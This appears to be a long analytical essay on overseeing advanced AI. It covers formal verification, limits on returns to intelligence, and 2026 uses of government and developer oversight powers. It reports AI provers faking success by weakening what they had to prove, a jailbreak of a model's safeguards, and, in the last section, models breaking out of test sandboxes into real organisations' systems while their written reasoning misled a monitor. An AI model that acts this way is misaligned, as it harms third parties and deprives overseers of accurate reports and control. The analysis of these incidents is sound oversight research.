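seL4 is a kernel, the core of an operating system, and one of the best-known pieces of verified software. Verifying it took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an intermediate stage, when Claude could complete many complex proof steps alone but an expert still had to act as its "project manager".

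In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced security proofs for 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs reuse). Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), and the project took a few weeks.

The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected result of each test into a statement about all inputs up to a certain size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that each of 239 test programs will exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

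The proofs apply to single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. They don't cover parts of a library that the tests never use. Claude had to patch bugs in some libraries first, and it could not complete proofs for some other targets. Proving that a program doesn't crash also doesn't prove that its output is correct, since an image library could display every photograph upside down without crashing.

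In November, Google DeepMind proved something closer to what users care about. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified security properties of code from the messaging app Signal. One was forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. But according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proofs cover only a small program for one-to-one messaging, leave out key generation, and rely on assumptions about the underlying cryptography. As a check, the team put two old bugs back into the code, and further proofs showed that each violated a security theorem.

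The AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specification and processor model that people have to trust. A reviewer reading 300 lines an hour could get through those 26,000 lines in about 11 working days. Nobody has to read the proofs, which would take more than ten years at that rate.

An AI that writes proofs can make its job easier by changing what it has to prove. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports false successes in its experiments. Its final system therefore rejects any change that weakens the claim or adds to what people must trust. It accepts a proof only if the whole library still passes a check against the original human-written requirements.

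A program can have bugs even when the proofs about it are sound. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes 105 million test runs of a verified program, which revealed no memory errors in the application's own code but two bugs outside what the proofs covered. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and say instead which properties of which program they have proved.

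### Machines that run only proven code

Three years before these results, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed controlling superhuman AI in the same way. They argue that a superintelligence can't do what is provably impossible, just as it can't prove a falsehood. They want powerful AI to consist of proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof that it meets a given specification. Computer chips, drones and laboratory machines would not operate without a valid proof.

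One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus. The group would have to defeat a separate check at every stage, because the chips would not run an uncertified AI model, the design software would not produce an unsafe design, and the DNA synthesis machine would not start without a proof of safety.

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps:

1. Discover the necessary algorithms and knowledge.
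2. Write the specification.
3. Write code to meet it.
4. Prove that the code does so.

They would give the first, third and fourth steps to AI and leave the specification to people, with AI helping them notice what they had left out. In 2023 they thought the hard parts were writing the code and proving it correct. The 2026 projects make AI's share of the work look much more feasible, at least for ordinary programs.

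Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable AI, because a hostile superintelligence would probably find any flaw that a proof hadn't ruled out. But a proof about a chip's design doesn't rule out every physical attack on the chip, and the approach would require every manufacturer in the world to take part. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with nuclear weapons, biological laboratories, and the chips that run advanced AI.

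### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) generalizes this proposal to allow guarantees about probabilities as well as certainties. The general version requires three parts, which a warehouse robot with an AI choosing its route can illustrate.

The **world model** describes how the system affects its surroundings. For the robot, it might state that the brakes respond within 0.5 seconds and slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second, and that people move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction.

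The **safety specification** describes which effects are acceptable. In this case, the robot must never be moving when it touches a person.

The **verifier** shows that the system meets the specification, provided that the world model is right. If the robot's speed is v, its response time t, its braking rate b and the top speed of a person u, the clear distance it needs is

d = vt + v²/(2b) + u(t + v/b)

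The first two terms give the distance the robot covers before it stops, and the last gives the distance a person could walk towards it in that time. At 2 metres per second, the robot needs 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 metres. A small program that brakes whenever anyone comes within 5 metres will therefore keep the robot safe, however clever the AI that plans its route. On a wet floor that halves the braking rate, the robot needs 8 metres, so the proof no longer applies.

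Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide.

| Part | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A black-box simulator that learned from data | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited |
| Safety specification | Human judges' intuitions about the system | Separate pieces that AI writes and people audit |
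| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proven upper limit on the chance of failure |

A proof short enough for a person to read ranks higher still, though a proof checker makes that unnecessary.

### How much of the world can anyone model?

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a model can allow for a range of behaviour without predicting which will occur. This is their answer to the common objection that nobody can predict a crowd or an economy well enough to prove anything about it. The robot's model, for example, lets people walk in any direction. A wider range makes the guarantee more reliable but the system less useful. If people might run at 6 metres per second, the robot needs 11 metres of clear space and will rarely reach full speed in a busy warehouse.

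The guarantee can also take account of the chance that the model is wrong. If this chance is at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in the real world over n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A robot that runs all year with an error rate of at most one in a million per hour has at least a 99.1% chance of not breaking the rule that year. For 1,000 robots, the guaranteed chance that none breaks it is only about 0.02%. The true chance may be much higher, but the proof doesn't establish that.

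Someone also has to estimate ε. With software, people can compare the model with the real program. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents write a formal model of parts of CPython, the program that runs most Python code. The agents tested each piece against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything. Nobody can rerun an economy or an epidemic tens of thousands of times to see where a model fails. An estimate from ordinary conditions may also be much too low for an AI that searches through unusual plans, since some plans will look good only because the model is wrong about them.

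Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because engineers can then monitor the assumptions. For example, a self-driving car could pull over when the weather no longer fits its model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists such work as a priority but says models with formal guarantees remain hard to build.

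### Writing down what counts as harm

A rule about moving robots is easier to state than a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, and people disagree about borderline cases. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, points out that nobody can verify a property without first expressing it, and that TLA+, a popular specification language, can't express every property. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, because engineers can define what a correct engine does but have no formula for a good seat.

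People could measure something simpler than harm, such as hospital admissions, but an AI that tries hard to keep admissions down might discourage sick people from seeking help. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that such substitutes tend to fail when an AI optimizes hard for them, and that specifications for capable systems may need to be very accurate.

Their most practical answer is to require more caution than safety needs. For example, a rule that an AI may not affect anything outside its own computer would prevent many harms without defining any of them, but it would also prevent most of the good it could do. They also point out, correctly, that other approaches to AI safety usually need some formal statement of what a system should aim for. But developers who train on human judgments can correct a bad statement as they go, whereas people may trust a proof too much to keep looking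 for mistakes.

### Proving things about neural networks

Modern AI systems are neural networks with huge numbers of learned parameters, and Tegmark and Omohundro think their inner workings are too messy to verify easily. They propose using neural networks to discover knowledge, then having AI turn it into ordinary code that it can prove things about. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* illustrates a limit of this approach with the example of a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket but couldn't write down how they recognise their own mother. If much of what makes an AI useful is similarly hard to write down, the verified version will be much less capable.

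Another answer is to leave the network unverified and check what it produces. Nobody has proved that Claude, a neural network, is safe, yet people can rely on its proofs about the 123 libraries within their stated limits. The same approach works for the robot, because the braking program doesn't depend on how the AI chose its route. The program still needs sensors to detect people, and if those sensors use a neural network, the proof needs an assumption about how often the network fails to detect someone.

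This suggests limiting an AI to outputs that come with proofs of narrow properties. People might accept code only if it is proven unable to leak a password, or use a DNA synthesis machine that provably cannot make any sequence on a list of known pathogens. Such rules are fairly easy to state, and they hold even if the AI is hostile, as long as the model of the machine is right. But a capable enough AI might design a dangerous pathogen that isn't on the list.

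### Who can judge the specification?

The capability gap hardly affects proof checking, but it makes it harder for people to tell whether a specification rules out what they fear. The rule "The robot must not be moving when it touches a person" is equally easy to read whether a novice or a superintelligence plans the route, but the superintelligence will know many more ways to obey it and still do damage, such as parking robots across a fire exit. A reviewer has to anticipate these or learn of them from someone else.

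Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, say that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions as proofs have come to take less effort. People can reduce the work of writing specifications by reusing them. Theorem's *lf-lean* proposes writing one program that generates the specifications for a whole class of tasks. When code is translated between programming languages, for instance, the new program must always behave like the old one. The human effort then stays the same however much code AI translates. This is one of the better answers to an unbounded gap, but it works only for tasks that share a requirement people already understand.

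For new kinds of task, AI will probably write much of the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also criticise proposed specifications and find cases where two of them give different results. A manager who can't follow 10,000 lines of logic can still say whether a robot should stop in front of a fire exit. But an AI chooses which cases the manager sees, so a dishonest AI could leave out one that matters. As in debate, a second AI might find that case if it is about as capable as the first.

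World models raise the same difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then an accurate enough model of the world must be possible. But people might not be able to audit that model. An AI might predict an economy using thousands of quantities that no economist has a name for, and a proof based on its predictions would be only as trustworthy as the AI.

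If the capability gap stops growing while experts can still audit such models with help from AI, proofs could cover much of what advanced systems do. If it keeps growing, people could still rely on proofs that a program won't crash or that a payment stays under its limit, but they would be less and less able to tell what else an AI's plan might do.

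## Whether returns to intelligence diminish enough to keep human judgment competitive

Most of the oversight methods described so far work less well as the capability gap grows. Some people expect the gap to stop mattering because they think extra intelligence will soon stop improving decisions. If the best possible doctor would treat patients only slightly better than a good human doctor, the gap that matters for overseeing an AI doctor is bounded and small, and human judgment stays useful however intelligent AI becomes.

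This argument needs two claims that people often treat as one: that performance has a ceiling, and that people are already near it. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. Someone who always guesses heads is right 70% of the time, and a superintelligence that can't see the toss will do no better, so anyone who has noticed the bias is at the ceiling. Chess has a ceiling too, but the best people are hundreds of Elo points below it. The largest gap that can ever open at a task is

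largest possible gap = ceiling − human performance

and a ceiling alone doesn't make this small. In Microsoft's diagnosis study, for example, the AI system was right more than twice as often as generalist physicians on the hardest cases, so the physicians were a long way below any ceiling.

Heninger and Johnson point out in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that people can perform close to the best possible level for opposite reasons. Tic-tac-toe is so easy that people play it almost perfectly, while some tasks are so hard that even a superintelligence would do them badly. An overseer can check every move of a tic-tac-toe program. On the very hard tasks, the AI has little advantage, but the overseer still can't tell whether its advice is good.

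### How far ahead anyone can predict

Chaotic systems are the clearest case of a task that is hopeless for everyone. In these systems, a small error in measuring the present grows exponentially. If the error starts at e₀ and grows at rate λ, it reaches e₀ × e^(λt) after time t. A forecast is useful until the error reaches the largest size E that anyone can tolerate, so it lasts for

T = (1/λ) × ln(E/e₀)

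Measuring ten times more precisely adds ln(10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, to this time, however good the measurements already were. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every day and a half and start at 1% of the tolerable size. The forecast then stays within tolerance for 10 days. Measurements ten times as precise would extend that to 15 days, and measurements a million times as precise would extend it to 40.

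According to Heninger and Johnson, real weather simulations become less accurate than historical averages after about 10 days. Short-range forecasts have improved at a roughly steady pace, and Heninger and Johnson suspect this is because exponentially more computing has been applied to an exponentially harder problem. Some of the uncertainty can never be removed, because quantum mechanics rules out perfectly precise measurements. A superintelligence would therefore be little better than we are at predicting whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon next year.

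But getting results doesn't always require long forecasts. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post points out that people cope with weather partly by preparing for whatever comes, and that an expert pinball player keeps the ball where its path is easy to control. A system that can correct its course every second only has to predict one second ahead. Other commenters reply that this kind of steering fails once the system loses contact with whatever it is steering, so an overseer who can cut the connection has some protection.

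Heninger and Johnson also think chaos in the human brain might make it harder for a superintelligence to control someone precisely over a long period. That may be true, but ordinary fraudsters do well without predicting anyone's thoughts, because they approach many people and need to fool only a few.

### When physical inputs are the bottleneck

Even perfect decisions can achieve only so much with a given set of tools. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording gives the example of baseball in *Intelligence saturation*: a player with an infinitely good brain would still miss some balls, because his arms and legs move only so fast. He and the economist Ioana Marinescu build a model of the whole economy on this idea. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, combine physical input P and intelligence I into output Y:

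Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here τ is the weight on physical input, and ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, the two are complements, and more of one is of limited use without more of the other. If ρ is positive, they are substitutes. With equal weights, P = 1 and ρ = −1, the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/I)

Raising intelligence from 1 to 10 lifts output from 1 to 1.82, but no amount of intelligence can lift it past 2. The result depends heavily on ρ.

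| Intelligence | Output if ρ = −1 | Output if ρ = −0.67 | Output if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.11 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 2.64 | 30.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 2.79 | 266 |
| Limit | 2 | 2.83 | None |

Kording and Marinescu use the middle value of ρ in their main simulations. Nobody has measured ρ directly, so they borrowed an estimate of how easily machines and workers replace each other in American manufacturing.

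Kording and Marinescu also cite evidence that the returns to intelligence already diminish. Research productivity falls by 8% to 10% a year across the fields that economists have studied. Computers and the internet added at most about one percentage point to annual growth. A study of gifted children tested two future Nobel laureates and rejected both because their IQ scores were too low. These findings show that intelligence is one factor among several, but the IQ evidence covers only the human range, and research productivity may be falling because problems are getting harder, in which case cleverer researchers could still help. Their evidence on AI comes from the chatbots of 2023 to 2025, which saved Danish workers about 3% of their time but were much less capable than today's systems.

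When ρ is −1, output can't exceed 2P, but an AI that designs better factories and robots increases P and so raises the limit on what its own intelligence can achieve. A commenter on Kording's essay suspects that a lack of intelligence is the main limit on robots, in which case AI progress would soon increase physical input too.

The model is more reassuring about overseeing some tasks than others. An AI that invents a drug still needs factories, patients and years of trials, so people have time to watch what happens. But hiding a flaw in a program or talking someone out of a shutdown requires hardly any physical input. Kording and Marinescu would class these as pure intelligence tasks, and a shortage of trucks or laboratories doesn't limit how good a system can get at them.

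### Can people keep up by using AI?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the most influential case for human competitiveness, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they think the important question is who has power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Like Grace, they attribute people's power to accumulated knowledge and tools, not better brains. They consider AI another such tool, so they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than "people acting with the help of AI".

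In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat chess as an exception and think engines win there because they do long calculations quickly. They think few real tasks are like this, and that where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people can build narrow automatic tools and stay in charge of the whole. In many other areas they expect a high "irreducible error", meaning errors nobody could avoid because the events are partly random, and they think people are already near that limit. Their two examples are predicting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests.

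Narayanan updated the argument in a conference talk published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He describes a race between people who use AI and AI acting alone, and thinks people can win it. He also reports that over about two years, the accuracy of leading AI agents rose dramatically, but their reliability improved by only 5 to 10 percentage points. An agent that is right 70% of the time might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably at any task 30% of the time. A company can safely automate the tasks that the first kind of agent always gets right, but someone has to check everything the second kind does.

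Narayanan limits his claim, however. He says the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that rapidly improves itself.

For oversight, the weak point in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is its reliance on people working "with the help of AI". If people keep up only because an AI helps them, their judgment is only as good as that help, and the helper may be dishonest or share the blind spots of the system they are overseeing. Earlier experiments also found that people working with AI usually do worse than whichever of the two is better alone. So Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about how much a person with AI can achieve, even as the person contributes less and less of it.

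They rely on good judgment but also want audits, automatic shut-offs and strict limits on what each system can access, so that greater capability doesn't turn into greater power. Many of these measures would work even if human judgment were far below any upper limit.

### A rounder ball

François Chollet argued in 2017 that AI couldn't rapidly improve itself far beyond us. In March 2026 he made a related conjecture, that intelligence has an upper limit, in posts that the economics writer Noah Smith quotes at length on Noahpinion. Chollet describes intelligence as a "conversion ratio", or how efficiently a mind turns information into skill. He compares improving it to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller, because polishing a nearly round ball changes little. He grants that even clever people aren't quite at the limit, and that machines have other advantages, such as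 speed and perfect recall, but thinks people can get most of these from external tools.

Smith had suggested something similar a year earlier. He points out that a great mathematician seems superhuman at mathematics but only fairly smart about where to have lunch, perhaps because there isn't much more to know about lunch. He also quotes Clifford Sosin's argument that a better reasoner fills the gaps between known facts faster but "doesn't produce new facts", so someone still has to run the experiments.

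Chollet's conjecture is hard to test because nobody can measure how close a mind is to the limit on learning efficiency. The conjecture would also help overseers less than it seems to, because that limit doesn't bound the gap at any particular task if AI's advantage comes from speed, memory and experience. For example, if two people learn equally efficiently but one has studied medicine for a thousand years, the other will not be able to supervise her surgery.

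Smith has a further reason for doubt, "cloud laws", his term for patterns too complicated for a person to grasp or explain but regular enough for an AI to exploit. Human language may follow such laws, since researchers made little progress in decades of looking for simple rules behind it, while AI models learned to write fluently from examples. If economies or epidemics also follow cloud laws, an AI could control them reliably without being able to explain its decisions in a way its overseers could understand. Pencils, paper and meetings wouldn't solve this, because people would still have to reduce the pattern to something one person can tell another.

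### Forecasting as a test

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about geopolitical forecasting is specific enough to check. If people are near the limit of forecasting accuracy, AI systems should catch up with the best human forecasters and then stop improving. Scott Alexander, in his Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, calls this a great test case and expects a fairly clear answer within a year or two.

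So far AI has caught up with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events. By late 2025, one AI system was statistically indistinguishable from them on a test called ForecastBench, according to *AIA Forecaster* (2025). In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several more systems had reached this level. For the first time, one also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions, often about unusual events, from prediction markets and similar platforms.

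The human side of this comparison is out of date because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated since then. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, written on behalf of superforecasters, objects that AI systems are being compared with human performance at one point in the past. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, where people and AI systems competed on the same live questions, people took the top two places and an AI came third.

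Market prices are not quite at the limit of what anyone could know, though some results make them look like a ceiling on forecasting accuracy. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 human and AI forecasters on ForecastBench and found that none reliably beat the market prices they were given on market questions. *AIA Forecaster* tested its system on 1,610 harder market questions. The system did slightly worse than the market, but combining its forecasts with the market's gave better forecasts than the market alone. The system's forecasts therefore contained information that the prices lacked.

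If forecasting has a ceiling near human level, a superforecaster overseeing an AI could tell whether its prediction about an election was reasonable, however capable the AI was. This wouldn't extend to events the AI could influence, because only the AI would know its plans.

### Small edges and many copies

An AI that is only slightly better than people at each decision can end up far ahead. A side that wins each round of a contest 52% of the time will win a series of 101 rounds about 66% of the time, and a series of 1,001 rounds about 90% of the time. In Kording and Marinescu's model with ρ = −1, a company that raises its intelligence from 10 to 1,000 gets only 10% more output, but in a close market that may be enough to drive out a competitor that kept people in charge.

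Alexander met a startup founder who said his forecasting AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. At a 2% gain per bet, with all winnings reinvested, this would take about 550 bets. People can also beat prediction markets, but they may need hours to find and study each opportunity, while an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week. The founder also said he couldn't repeat this, because the AI had already taken most of the easy profits and was now competing with similar systems. The total gain was therefore limited, but the AI reached that limit before slower competitors did.

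Copies increase this advantage. Smith points out that a country can't quickly increase its population, but a company can run more AI agents by building more data centres. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post imagines an AI equivalent to 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious people, each thinking 100 times as fast as normal. It couldn't predict next year's weather either, and none of its members would have a thought that a person couldn't have. But it could do in an afternoon what would take all of humanity many years, and people could review only a tiny fraction of the work.

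Diminishing returns to intelligence help human oversight most when the overseer judges one decision at a time and can take as long as necessary. They help much less when AI makes many decisions quickly, or when waiting means losing ground to competitors. AI's lead in the amount of work done can keep growing even if its lead in judgment is bounded.

### AI and professionals in November 2026

Measurements from November 2026 show AI advancing very fast on tasks with checkable answers, while people remain ahead on much of the work that calls for judgment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model can complete 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing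 about tenfold a year. They were around an hour in March 2025 and now reach 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

A model with a 27-hour time horizon still fails half the time on tasks that take a professional 27 hours, and its score usually comes from an automatic check. The horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can replace a professional for that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that performance falls substantially when graders assess the work as a whole. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks resemble oversight, since one involves working out how to test a system and the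 other judging an argument without an answer key.

The research group Epoch AI tried to automate its own work, including research planning and graphic design, and graded the results by the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best models scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% by 17 November, but that none of six models met the standard on any task. The models tended to stick with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a good reason to keep human reviewers for now.

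AI agents have improved fastest at freelance work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on real paid projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at launch. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. Professionals still did better on most of the projects.

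AI research is an important case because diminishing returns there would slow the growth of the capability gap itself. METR studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was doing more of the research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns so far. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop extra research labour from helping much. It doesn't rule out such a shortage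 later, which he always considered more plausible.

### What a trend can show about a ceiling

A steady trend is good evidence against a ceiling just above the current level, but weak evidence against one further away. Suppose time horizons follow a logistic curve, which starts out exponential and then levels off. At a tenth of the ceiling, the proportional growth rate is still 90% of its initial value, so a doubling time of 3.6 months would have lengthened only to 4 months, which would be easy to miss. If today's horizon is 27 hours, a ceiling of 270 hours, or about seven working weeks, could therefore be almost invisible in the data.

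A plateau in scores can also mislead. The Remote Labor Index can't go above 100%, even if AI work becomes far better than a professional's. Scores from human graders may level off once the AI is more capable than they are. Time horizons have no fixed maximum, but researchers need people to complete the same tasks for comparison, so the measure can't cover tasks that no person can do.

People's current lead in designing tests or planning research doesn't show that they are near a ceiling. In 1990 the best chess players were still better than any computer, but it was possible to play many hundreds of Elo points above their level. Better evidence of a ceiling would be several AI systems, built in different ways, all matching the best people at a task and then staying at that level for years while they improved at other things. Forecasting may turn out like this. The Forecasting Research Institute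 planned to collect new predictions from superforecasters in autumn 2026, which would at least update the comparison with people.

A ceiling on returns to intelligence would also have to apply to the tasks that matter for oversight. People could match any AI at predicting elections and still be far worse than one at hiding a backdoor in a million lines of code. None of the November measurements covers how well a system can deceive its overseers.

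## How oversight powers have been used on real AI systems

In 2026 governments and developers used several oversight powers on some of the world's most capable AI systems. None of these systems is far more capable than people overall, so these cases can't show how the same powers would work across a very large gap. But the gap differs by task. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's Claude Mythos 5 model as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, and most of the year's uses of these powers involved that ability.

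### Two models withdrawn within hours

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while only a small group of trusted partners could use Mythos 5. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either one. The company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says that the cutoff took a few hours and that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

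To do this, the government needed a legal power and a company that obeyed, but no official had to out-think the model. It also helped that customers used the models over the internet without having their own copies, since nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

Deciding whether to stop the models required more knowledge. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Rozenshtein, former White House AI adviser David Sacks considered this a grave danger and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the finding minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that it had received only verbal evidence and that the order gave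 no details of the security concern.

Anthropic then tested eight other models, some of them much weaker, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from attackers. A decision to shut down a model should depend on the extra risk of leaving it on, which officials could estimate only by comparing it with other models. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, and its test covered only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. IAPP reports that officials regarded Amazon's findings as sufficient proof, while nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked them to lift the restrictions.

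The evidence improved while the models were offline. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests. Government researchers tested the safeguards. On 26 June the government let some organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to Tech Policy Press. Fable 5 returned for everyone on 1 July. Shutting a model down on suspicion and testing it afterwards is reasonable when a mistaken shutdown is easy to reverse, but much harder to justify once hospitals or power grids depend on the model.

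OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June at the request of the government, which approved a broad launch in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies now need permission in practice, although the president's June order on AI disclaims any licensing requirement. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the government still had not published its framework for these decisions by October. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether the decisions depended on how the models behaved. Rozenshtein notes that the government was already in a separate dispute with Anthropic and reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

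### What the European Commission can find out

The European Commission has had a wider range of powers since 2 August. It can request information, get access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to reduce risks, and have a model restricted or recalled (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The Commission prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues.

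The first big test came after AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during testing. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. By early December it was reportedly preparing formal investigations, which might open that month or in January, though a spokesperson said it was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The law exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during testing.

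A regulator can fine a company without understanding its model better than the company does, but it has to show that the company failed in some duty, such as assessing risks. So far the Commission has relied heavily on the companies for information. Foo (2026) reported for Reuters in July that both companies had briefed officials on the incidents. The Commission also has some ways to learn what a company would rather not disclose. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission can interview a company's staff, has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and is adding 38 people to its AI Office. The added staff may not be enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

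### Months before anyone noticed

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and described what it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its Claude models had been taking tests in which they had to break into fictional targets. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the test environment had given them access. In three cases, models had broken into the systems of real organisations.

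Anthropic began the search on 23 July and had found all three cases by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so nobody had noticed it for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed either. In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident from January, which its first search had missed.

The evidence was in records that nobody had read closely enough. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything, so for the most part the models had not outwitted their overseers. The company says that watching the logs in real time would have helped. The fastest response came from an ordinary automatic check. When Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful package to a public software repository, the repository's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it.

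Occasional spot checks would probably have missed all three incidents, which involved only 6 of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched. Someone reading a random 1% of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six.

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending ten minutes on each would need about 770 working years. The wider search found nothing else as serious. But the reviewer came from the same model family as the systems under investigation, and related models may overlook the same things.

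Anthropic took longer to work out why the models had acted this way than to find the incidents. In July it said the models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation, as they had written in their reasoning. By September it considered that claim too strong. Its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, and the model usually continued until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

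The same written reasoning also misled an AI monitor when Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old incidents. This monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, accepted Mythos 5's claim that nothing was real and would have missed the incident. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. A wider capability gap would make misleading reasoning a bigger problem, because overseers would depend more on a system's own account of what it was doing.

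People outside Anthropic have also begun to check. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's testing. METR is investigating Anthropic's four incidents and can interview the company's employees.

### Oversight demand and oversight capacity

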